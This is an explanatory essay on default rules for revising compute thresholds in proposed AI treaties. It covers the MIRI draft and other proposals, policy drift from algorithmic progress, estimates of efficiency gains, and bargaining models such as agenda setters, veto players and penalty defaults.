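# Default rules when treaty parties cannot agree on revising a compute threshold

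## Compute thresholds in a treaty and what deadlock means

A compute threshold is the amount of computation at which a legal duty or ban begins. Training an AI model takes a very large but countable number of arithmetic operations. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted international treaties that would ban training runs above a set number of operations, or require developers to report them and accept supervision. This number needs revising from time to time, partly because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation. If states cannot agree on a revision, the treaty's default rule determines what applies. It may keep the old number, bring in a new one automatically, or let the limit lapse.

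As of October 2026, no treaty with a compute threshold is in force. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full annotated treaty text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants states to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also works only from proposals in considering how states might loosen a compute limit.

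### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures a quantity; FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Simple multiplication links the two:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

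The MIRI draft rates the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, at 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would perform 10^22 operations in roughly a week and 10^24 in about two years. Because a developer knows each term in this calculation at least approximately before a run begins, the draft can require an estimate of total FLOP in advance.

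That timing is the main reason drafters settle for compute. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before they exist. They would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Compute serves as a proxy because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that this is an observed tendency and not a law of nature, and describe the threshold as a first filter for models that may pose a high risk.

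Compute thresholds are also attractive because outsiders can partly verify compliance. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, only a handful of firms make those chips, and the facilities that house them use a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By the multiplication above, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in twelve days at full speed. Satellite images alone would not be enough to police a limit at that level, so the MIRI draft adds declared facilities, chip tracking and resident inspectors. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing domestic rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

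The unit of compute is also open to dispute. Chips can calculate in longer or shorter number formats, and they run faster in the shorter ones. The MIRI draft uses either the raw count of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An earlier text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting other formats. Two treaties could therefore both set a limit of 10^24 FLOP and forbid different training runs, and a body with the power to revise the counting method could change the effective limit without changing the number.

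### Caps and triggers

A cap is a threshold above which the treaty prohibits training. A trigger is a threshold above which training remains lawful but the developer must report it, obtain approval or accept monitoring. The MIRI draft has two caps and one trigger:

- No one may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- No one may carry out post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP.
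- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it beforehand, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, use only approved techniques, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.

Developers need no permission below 10^22 FLOP. The separate threshold for post-training addresses models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those copies, so the draft forbids large improvements to them by counting any further training of an older model as post-training. The main cap is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The treaty's technical body may license particular activities above 10^24 FLOP, such as medical systems,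 unless the United States or China vetoes the exception.

Other drafters chose very different numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four gave numbers; most of the others were studies of verification. The four are MIRI's, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, all in their 2025 versions. The table also includes Miotti's 2023 draft.

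| Proposal | Cap (FLOP) | Trigger (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, and the trigger in two proposals is higher than the cap in two others. Miotti is the first author of both a 10^24 and a 10^27 proposal, two years apart. All of these people want a limit, and governments with companies to protect are unlikely to start closer together. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study.

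### Who may change the number

In domestic law, revising a compute threshold is an administrative matter. The EU AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and Scholefield and colleagues note that it leaves the EU's AI Office to update that figure. Treaty parties have no such office unless they create one and agree to be bound by its decisions.

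Because changing a treaty's main text usually requires a formal amendment, drafters try to keep numbers out of it. They put them in a technical annex that is easier to revise, or leave them to a treaty body. MIRI's commentary cites the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which its parties have never amended. The NPT leaves the details of nuclear inspection to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for technical changes than for amendments. MIRI put its own figures in the articles for clarity, but expects a real agreement to place them elsewhere.

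An easier procedure still needs a voting rule. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no party present formally objects, so a single party can block it. Under majority voting, a decision passes if more than half of the votes support it, so the losing side must accept a threshold it opposed.

MIRI has published drafts of both kinds. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has the same FLOP figures. Its Executive Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. When the technical staff propose a new threshold, the Council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then votes. A majority of the members present and voting adopts the change; otherwise the Council rejects it. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could reset the threshold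 for every party, even if the United States and China both voted against it. Amendments to the main text are much harder because, under the draft's Article XIV, every party must accept them.

Moving the figures from an article to an annex would bring in a second body with a less certain voting rule. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the Conference of the Parties can revise annexes on the Council's recommendation. Every member state has a vote in the Conference, but the article on the Conference sets only a quorum, not a required majority.

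The later MIRI draft, of November 2025, initially reduces the Council to two members, the United States and China, and requires consensus between them. Under Article III's default rule, the Council does not adopt a proposed change if it cannot reach consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can alter a threshold alone, but only for thirty days. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement adapts faster when fewer parties have to consent to a change. That is true, but it leaves out the veto that each of the two members now holds and that neither had in the earlier draft's fifteen-member Council. The later draft removes the danger that an outvoted power gives its twelve months' notice and leaves, but it makes stalemate easy, which was unlikely under the earlier draft.

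### Three kinds of deadlock

A threshold is deadlocked when at least one party wants a different number and the treaty's procedure does not produce a decision. A proposal that loses a majority vote does not create a deadlock, because the members have decided to keep the old figure. The consequences of deadlock depend a good deal on what the parties disagree about.

The parties may deadlock over lowering the cap because one believes that a training run just under it has become dangerous, while the other doubts the evidence or has companies training at that size. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body tests models trained under the agreement, partly to learn whether the thresholds need revising, but neither Council member has to vote for a change because of the results.

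The parties may deadlock over raising the threshold. Finke imagines a cap that rises in steps as the parties meet what he calls relaxation conditions, such as a finding by an expert council that safety research has advanced far enough. States might reject such a finding, he writes, because they weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the experts, or are more or less cautious. Some may also work to keep the limit in place after development has become safe. MIRI's conditions for lifting restrictions include years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and its text leaves the exact terms open.

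MIRI's commentary defends the consensus rule by pointing to this second dispute. Because both Council members must agree, the agreement can withstand short-term pressure to relax its thresholds. This justifies a veto over raising a threshold but not over lowering one, since either member can also block the tightening of a cap that has become too generous. The commentary points to regular review conferences, like those of the NPT, as a way to strengthen a treaty that is hard to amend. Such a conference can interpret obligations and add voluntary measures, but it cannot by itself lower a threshold from 10^24 to 10^23.

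The third kind of deadlock is a breakdown, in which no vote takes place because the parties stop meeting or one of them stays away.

A draft treaty that leaves out a default rule still has one, as Miotti's text shows. It sets a cap that "will start at" 10^24 FLOP, recognises that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, and has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. It contains no voting rule for that review, no amendment clause, and no provision for what follows if the review fails. A future international agency would adjust the thresholds, but the parties undertake only to negotiate in good faith about creating one. If the Geneva meeting ends without agreement, the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP because the parties have accepted no other figure.

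Under general treaty law, omitting a default rule also means in practice that the threshold stays the same. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), in the articles that Finke quotes, lets a treaty end only as its own terms provide or with the consent of all its parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, a party generally cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, which would be hard to argue about progress in AI methods when the treaty itself predicts that progress.

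If cooperation breaks down, the revision article may matter less than the clauses written for routine business. The MIRI draft is ambiguous about an absent Council member: one article requires consensus for the Council to act, while another lets the technical body change definitions subject to a veto, which an absent member could not cast. The draft is clearer about approvals. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written consent from inspectors from both countries, so if either country recalls its inspectors, no one can lawfully start such a run, and 10^22 becomes a cap a hundred times lower than the official one. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has the opposite default. A reported run is approved if the treaty's agency does not respond or ask for more time within 30 days, so if the agency stopped functioning, all reported runs up to 10^24 FLOP would be approved.

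## How an unchanged threshold changes in effect

If the parties cannot agree on a new cap, it stays at 10^24 FLOP, but developers can do more with that much compute each year. Political scientists use the term policy drift for cases like this, where changing circumstances alter the effect of a rule whose text stays the same. Jacob Hacker, an American political scientist, developed the idea in the early 2000s to explain how social protection in the United States could shrink without many formal cuts. The standard example is a minimum wage that does not rise with prices. The US federal minimum stayed at $7.25 an hour for more than fifteen years after July 2009, while consumer prices rose by over 40 per cent, so the lowest lawful wage bought much less even though Congress never voted to cut it. Hacker also saw drift as a political tactic, because opponents who lack the votes to repeal a rule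 can often block updates to it instead. A treaty party with a veto over revision can block updates to the compute cap in the same way.

A fixed compute threshold becomes looser in one way and broader in another, whereas inflation only erodes a fixed minimum wage. Better training methods let developers build more capable systems below the threshold, which loosens a cap. Cheaper chips and growing budgets let more developers train above it, so a trigger covers more of them than its drafters planned.

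### More capability for the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Suppose that the compute needed falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, a run at threshold T can then do what would have taken T × g^t at the start:

effective compute = T × g^t

Effective compute is training compute expressed in the units of a base year. To preserve the threshold's original effect, the parties would have to divide it by g each year. The table shows this calculation for a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

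| g | Effective compute at the cap after five years | Cap that would keep the original effect after five years | Years until a run of 10^22 FLOP matches the original cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| 16 | about 10^30 | about 10^18 | 1.7 |

Even at the lowest of these rates, g = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP frozen in 2025 would by 2030 allow training runs equivalent to more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP at 2025 efficiency. For comparison, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP.

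The last column concerns the MIRI draft's trigger of 10^22 FLOP. At g = 3, after little more than four years, a developer could use an unreported run to reach the capability that the cap originally marked. Lowering the cap in step would not fully solve this, because sixteen H100s, the cluster size at which monitoring starts in the draft, could reach the corrected cap of 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP in about three days at full speed. Barnett (2026) likewise argues in *The Closing Window* that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, developers can eventually train one on clusters that nobody monitors.

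### Estimates of g

For the years 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put g at about 3. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other two terms shrink as model size N and dataset size D grow. The team assumed that the effective values of N and D each grew by a constant factor every year, fitted those factors to past models, and converted the result into compute. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long initial run on general data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a literature review, gives it a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 on updated data. The review also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the team treated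 all developers as having equally good methods at any given date. Without that assumption, growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 by a different route. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

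C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the estimate of k is based on only twelve models. Using one family at a time gives a factor of 5 for the first Llama models, 4 for Llama 2, and 20 for Llama 3.1, and the three confidence intervals together span 1 to 50.

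Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, reported still higher rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he fitted a line over time to the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median slope gives g = 16, and a weighted average gives nearly 60. Individual slopes range from 2 to about 30,000, which casts doubt on the method. One reader suspected that two unusually wasteful early models had inflated the results. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed the same. After weighing other evidence, he estimates g at 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

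Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range much, but it helps explain it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separated progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular companies. Across 809 models, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between their earliest and latest release periods, or about 3.5 a year measured between the periods' midpoints. The least compute that any major developer needed for one low fixed score fell much further, by a factor of 50 over the full dataset (October 2022 to March 2025). With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of close to 8,000. Since a cap has to constrain the most efficient developer, an average for the field understates the drift. The Epoch AI review's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval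 of 2 to 50, though its author says the answer might change from one day to the next.

Scher's figures need particular care in the formula because they measure catch-up, or how fast developers reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than advancing because developers can train a small model on a large one's outputs, a technique called distillation. In an early case cited in the Epoch AI review, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation cannot make the small model better than the best model available to copy, so the table's figure of 10^30 FLOP is a result of the arithmetic, not a forecast. Under a cap set well below existing models, as MIRI's is, drift would probably be fast until developers caught up with those models and slower afterwards.

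### Progress under research restrictions

All these estimates come from years when companies were free to do any research and train at any scale. The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that inspectors would probably work from a list of approved algorithms that predate the agreement. A developer who used a newer algorithm in a monitored run would be in breach.

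The cap itself might also slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, presents evidence that some innovations save more compute in larger runs. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such innovations: the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. If they are right, much of the measured g came from growth in training runs, and a cap would end that growth. However, they extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10^18. According to the Epoch AI review, models also improved over the most recent year it covers without much growth in training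 compute, probably because of better data.

So g would probably be lower under such a treaty than in the estimates above, but nobody has measured by how much. MIRI calls its own thresholds a gamble that illicit research will not make it possible to build a disastrously capable system with 10^22 FLOP. Barnett expects research restrictions to be hard to verify. Inspectors might have to track and interview researchers, and states may refuse access to classified programmes. If AI systems learn to do AI research, rules aimed at human researchers would achieve far less. The restrictions also depend on continued cooperation. If a deadlock stopped all inspections, g could return to its unrestricted rate just when the parties are least able to lower the cap.

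The cap's effect would start to drift before the treaty began. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. By then, at g = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow three to nine times the effective compute its drafters intended.

### More models above the same number

The effect of a fixed compute threshold changes as training runs grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest runs has increased about fivefold a year. If only the largest run reaches a threshold one year, runs may routinely reach it a few years later.

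In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many models would pass various compute thresholds. It first estimated the largest training run of each future year from spending on the computing cluster, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then distributed the year's other models below that maximum, following the pattern of 2010 to 2024 and adjusting for how many models it expected to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then counted the models above each threshold. Its three scenarios differ in spending, the number of models and how many come close to the largest.

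| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 528 |

In the median scenario, 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and 80 do by 2028. Epoch AI tested the method on past data and found that its estimates of the yearly number of new models were off by an average of 5 over two years and 8.5 over five. The counts include only models that Epoch AI considers notable, for example because they set a record or attracted many citations. This matters little for the models trained with the most compute, but it leaves out many trained with less. In 2025 at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and fewer than half of them were notable.

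These projections assume no treaty. In the median scenario, more than 100 models exceed 10^27 FLOP by 2030, and even the highest proposed caps, those of *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre, would forbid them. Some of their developers might train just below the cap instead, which would add to the number of runs that need supervision. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will need either much more capacity or a threshold that moves. A shortage of inspectors could be serious under the MIRI draft, which requires them to approve each run above the trigger before it starts. If the parties froze the inspectors' budget along with the trigger, a reporting rule could end up delaying runs.

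### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the cost of a capable model, but only better algorithms and data change what a training run at a given compute threshold can produce. Cheaper chips let more developers afford such a run, but the same training program still produces the same model.

The two also change at very different rates. Epoch AI's median projection is that chip performance per dollar will grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year. MIRI estimates that a run at its cap costs around a million dollars. If chips improve at the projected rate for five years, the same run would cost about $270,000, and many more companies and universities could afford it, as could someone who wanted to train in secret. If g = 3 as well, the cost of a fixed capability would fall about 900-fold over the same five years, with cheaper hardware accounting for less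 than a factor of four.

Growth in effective compute at the frontier is a poor guide to how quickly a fixed compute cap changes in effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts that growth at about 10 times a year, but the figure multiplies gains from better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. A developer who obeys the cap cannot use cheaper chips or a larger budget to make a single run bigger, so only better algorithms can increase the run's effective compute.

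### Post-training and computation at the time of use

The formula uses a run's total FLOP to measure what a model can do, but developers can improve a finished model while adding little to that total. The Epoch AI review cites a 2023 estimate that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. It also cites a gain of roughly 10 times from the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Most estimates of g capture such gains poorly because companies publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

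MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training also becomes less restrictive as techniques improve. Each better technique that the research restrictions don't stop would let developers get more out of the same compute, and they could start from existing models trained with far more compute than the main cap allows.

A training threshold does not count inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models do better on hard tasks when they run for longer, which can make training look more efficient than it is. Scher checked his estimate against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was released seven and a half months earlier and used roughly ten times as much training compute. Only the older model exceeds MIRI's cap. But the newer model also wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, so some of its advantage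 came from computation that a training threshold does not count. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, since running a model for one task usually costs little compared with what a malicious user could spend.

Barnett takes the problem more seriously, and suggests that governments may also have to monitor inference if it can raise capabilities to dangerous levels. If reaching those levels takes a great deal of computation, it may be feasible only in large clusters that inspectors already watch, which he sees as a possible safeguard. That safeguard would weaken as inference became more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after allowing for better hardware. The estimate comes from a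 small set of openly available models over a short period. If the rate held for five years, a task that now needs a thousand chips would need about three.

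## How the fallback value shapes the bargaining: reversion points and veto players

Parties negotiating a compute threshold judge each proposal against what they will get if the talks fail. This outcome, called the reversion point, is the threshold, or lack of one, that the treaty's default rule produces. If the rule keeps the old threshold while training methods improve, the reversion point becomes looser every year, and a party that wants a loose cap has less reason to bargain. Economists and political scientists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly in votes on public budgets. Their models predict fairly exactly which values a default rule locks in and which side it favours.

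### Agenda setters and school budgets

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) models a local referendum on public spending. An official, the agenda setter, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that is set by law and that the official cannot change. The model assumes that every voter has one preferred level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level in either direction (single-peaked preferences). It also assumes that everyone votes, and that the official knows what the voters want and wants to spend as much as possible.

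Take a voter who would like to spend m dollars per pupil when the fallback is a lower amount, q. Suppose she minds spending too much and too little equally, a simplification that the original model does not need. She will then approve any budget up to

highest acceptable budget = m + (m − q) = 2m − q

If the median voter wants to spend $1,000 and the fallback is $800, she accepts up to $1,200. If the fallback is zero, she accepts up to $2,000, because having no school at all would be just as bad. The lower the fallback, the more the official can get. When the fallback is at or above what the median voter wants, no increase can pass. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because that weakens the threat of closed schools.

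*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) tests how the fallback affects proposals, using 111 Oregon school districts in the 1971–72 school year. Each district could levy a fallback amount without a vote, which the law based on the district's 1916 spending plus 6% a year. A district that had been frugal in 1916 therefore still had a low fallback in 1971, for reasons unrelated to its current needs. The paper estimates that schools could not stay open on less than about $211 per pupil. Districts with a fallback just under that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just over it.

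All 111 districts eventually passed a budget, 69 of them at the first attempt. The fallback changed the content of the deals, so a count of failed negotiations would have missed its effect entirely. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 put the same budget to the voters again and three asked for more. The threat of closure was real, since some Oregon districts had closed their schools for months after failed votes.

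Voters' beliefs about the fallback mattered as much as the fallback itself. State aid averaged $229 per pupil, enough to lift nearly every district above the closure threshold, but Ladha and colleagues found that people voted as if the aid did not exist. Treaty parties could make a similar mistake about a frozen cap, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that two governments could expect very different consequences from the same default rule.

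Oregon later changed the rule. From 1987 to 1990 the fallback was at least the previous year's budget, and *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to secure high spending. Not every official exploits a low fallback. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), a study of 544 New York districts, found that large districts behaved like budget-maximisers while small ones proposed roughly what the median voter wanted.

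### Veto players and the gridlock interval

A school budget needs only a majority, while a treaty revision under consensus needs the consent of every veto player. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the general theory in *Veto Players* (2002), which shows that policy becomes harder to change as veto players multiply and their preferences diverge, but that adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference.

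If the parties disagree only about one number and have single-peaked preferences, any value between the veto players' lowest and highest ideals will not change, because any move would take at least one veto player further from its ideal. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. A value outside the interval can change, since all the veto players want to move it in the same direction.

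For compute caps, the interval could be wide. If one veto player wanted the lowest cap that drafters have proposed and another wanted the highest, one of them would block any change to a cap within that thousandfold range. Majority voting, as in the Executive Council of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, shrinks the interval to roughly the cap that the median member prefers.

Fritz Scharpf's 1988 article on the "joint-decision trap" compared German federalism with the European Community, where member governments had to agree unanimously, or nearly so, on central policies. If governments fail to agree in a first negotiation, each remains free to act alone. Once a common policy exists and leaving is very costly, failure to agree means that the old policy continues, even if it has become wasteful. Scharpf's main European example was farm support, which went on producing surpluses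 because the governments that gained from it could block reform. They could also block a change to the voting rule. Treaty drafters face the same difficulty with a default rule, which is one clause among many before signature but can afterwards be kept in place by any party that benefits from it.

### A cap that two parties can veto

Suppose two parties, A and B, can each veto any change to the cap. Caps are given here as exponents, so 24 means 10^24 FLOP, and each party is assumed to care only about how far the cap is from its ideal on this scale. A wants 23, B wants 25, and the cap is 24. The gridlock interval runs from 23 to 25, so the cap stays at 24.

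Now suppose the compute needed for any given capability falls tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year, which is near the low end of the published estimates. Both parties still want to prevent the same capabilities, so both ideals fall by 1 every two years. After two years they are 22 and 24. The cap then has exactly the effect B wanted, without any concession from B.

After four years the ideals are 21 and 23, so a cap of 24 is too loose even for B. Because 24 is 1 away from B's ideal, B accepts anything from 22 to 24. If A makes the proposal, it can get 22. If B makes the proposal, it offers its ideal of 23, which A prefers to 24.

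A different default rule would change the outcome of the same meeting. Suppose the cap falls by 1 every two years unless the parties decide otherwise. By year four it stands at 22, inside the gridlock interval, so neither party can move it. But its effect has stayed constant, because a run at 22 can now do what a run at 24 could do at the start. Suppose instead that the cap reverts to a harsh 20. A then accepts anything from 20 to 22, and B accepts anything from 20 to 26. A can get its ideal of 21 by proposing it, and B can get 22 the same way, since A finds 22 no worse than 20. As in Romer and Rosenthal, an indifferent party is assumed to accept.

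| Default rule | Cap in year four if talks fail | Deal if A proposes | Deal if B proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number stays the same | 24 | 22 | 23 |
| It falls by 1 every two years | 22 | no deal, 22 stays | no deal, 22 stays |
| Harsh reversion | 20 | 21 | 22 |

Replacing the frozen number with the harsh reversion shifts the deal by 1 in A's favour, whoever proposes. The right to propose shifts it by the same amount in the proposer's favour. Drafters who argue over the default rule but leave the agenda to whoever chairs the meeting may therefore be neglecting an equally large influence on the deal.

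The outcome also depends on how often the parties meet. With monthly reviews, B would agree only to tiny cuts as its ideal fell, and the cap would follow B's ideal downwards. A gets a larger cut when reviews are rare, because the default has become worse for B by the time the parties meet, but A has to accept a looser cap until then.

The example depends on B's ideal cap falling as methods improve. If B's ideal stays at 25 because B doubts the evidence or puts its companies first, a frozen cap of 24 never leaves the gridlock interval.

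### When today's deal becomes tomorrow's default

In most treaties, an agreed number stays in force until the parties agree on another, so each deal sets the reversion point for the next. Economists call this an endogenous status quo, and it makes parties wary of concessions they would otherwise gladly make.

In the first year of the example, A's ideal cap is 23, B's is 25, and the current cap is 24. This case ignores progress. Tests reveal a danger that researchers will need a year to fix. For that year both ideals drop by 2, to 21 and 23, so both parties would prefer a cap of 23 to 24. But if they adopt 23, it becomes the new default. When the danger has passed, A's ideal is 23 again, and B cannot return to 24 without A's consent. B would be closer to its ideal by 1 for one year and further from it by 1 in every year after that. Unless B cares little about the future, it refuses, and the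 cap stays at 24 during the emergency even though both parties want it lower.

Dziuda and Loeper (2016) model this situation in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. The players' preferences change over time, their interests do not perfectly align, and an agreement applies until they reach a new one. They disagree more often than they would if something outside the negotiation fixed the status quo. Under certain conditions they never agree, which can happen even when their preferences are almost identical if they are patient enough. A government that plans decades ahead might therefore be harder to persuade in an emergency than one that thinks only of the next election.

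A lasting default can also help. *Mandatory versus discretionary spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to their own supporters over infinitely many periods. It compares discretionary spending, which stops unless the parties renew it, with mandatory spending, which continues until they change it. In the model, mandatory spending produced more of the public good. It also left both parties better off in expectation if they were patient, did not differ too much over the value of the good, and could not count on staying in power.

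In Bowen, Chen and Eraslan's model, patience makes a lasting default attractive because it protects a party that may lose power from its rival. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, patience causes gridlock because the players' own preferences change, and a lasting default can hold them to terms they no longer want. A compute treaty has some of each risk, but two permanent veto players facing fast technical change look more like the players in Dziuda and Loeper's model.

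Neither model accounts for progress, which changes the trap. If the ideals fall by 1 every two years, B's ideal reaches 23.5 in year three, as close to 23 as to 24, and B no longer has reason to regret the emergency cut. A frozen number therefore limits what B loses by agreeing to tighten, since better methods gradually undo the cut. But it increases what A loses by agreeing to loosen, because a higher number that A cannot reverse permits more each year. If the default instead fell in step with progress, B would lose this protection, and any extra cut would keep its effect until both parties agreed to reverse it.

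Drafters can also remove the trap directly by letting the parties agree on a change that does not become the next default. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues) found that purely discretionary and purely mandatory budgets both typically lead to inefficient results over time. Adding flexibility to mandatory programmes, such as sunset provisions or spending rules that depend on circumstances, could restore efficiency. An earlier version, *Efficiency of Mandatory and Discretionary Spending* (Chen, Zapal and colleagues, 2014), got the same result by letting the parties suspend a mandatory programme temporarily.

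In the example, a one-year cut to 23 with an automatic return to 24 would satisfy both parties. The emergency power in the later MIRI draft is similar, but it lasts only thirty days, which is short for a problem that takes a year to fix. A longer delegation creates other problems, which the political scientists Steven Callander and Keith Krehbiel have modelled.

### Defaults that nobody wants

If a bad fallback makes people accept deals, drafters might choose one that every party would dislike. This resembles the penalty default, which Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced in a 1989 article on contract law. Courts usually fill a gap in a contract with the term that most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that the law should sometimes supply a term that at least one side would not want, so that the parties have to settle the matter themselves or reveal what they know. Their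 clearest example is American sales law, under which a court can supply a reasonable price if the contract omits one, but generally refuses to enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The default quantity is effectively zero, so parties write the quantity down.

A penalty default can work on a buyer and seller just by prompting them to state a quantity, which takes almost no effort. Parties to a deadlocked treaty have already talked and still disagree, so the default must be worse for each veto player than some compromise that the others would also accept. The harsh reversion to 20 meets this condition in the example.

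The United States tried a penalty of this kind in the Budget Control Act of 2011. Congress created a twelve-member committee, half from each party, to find at least $1.2 trillion in deficit reduction over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts known as the sequester would follow, split evenly between defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and other programmes, many of which Democrats wanted to protect. Both sides described the cuts as crude and damaging, and Congress had designed them to be so.

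The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress delayed the cuts by two months at the start of 2013, and they took effect on 1 March, removing about $85 billion from that year's budget. In April, when unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights, Congress passed a fix within days. It eased the cuts more broadly in December 2013 with a two-year budget deal that restored about $63 billion.

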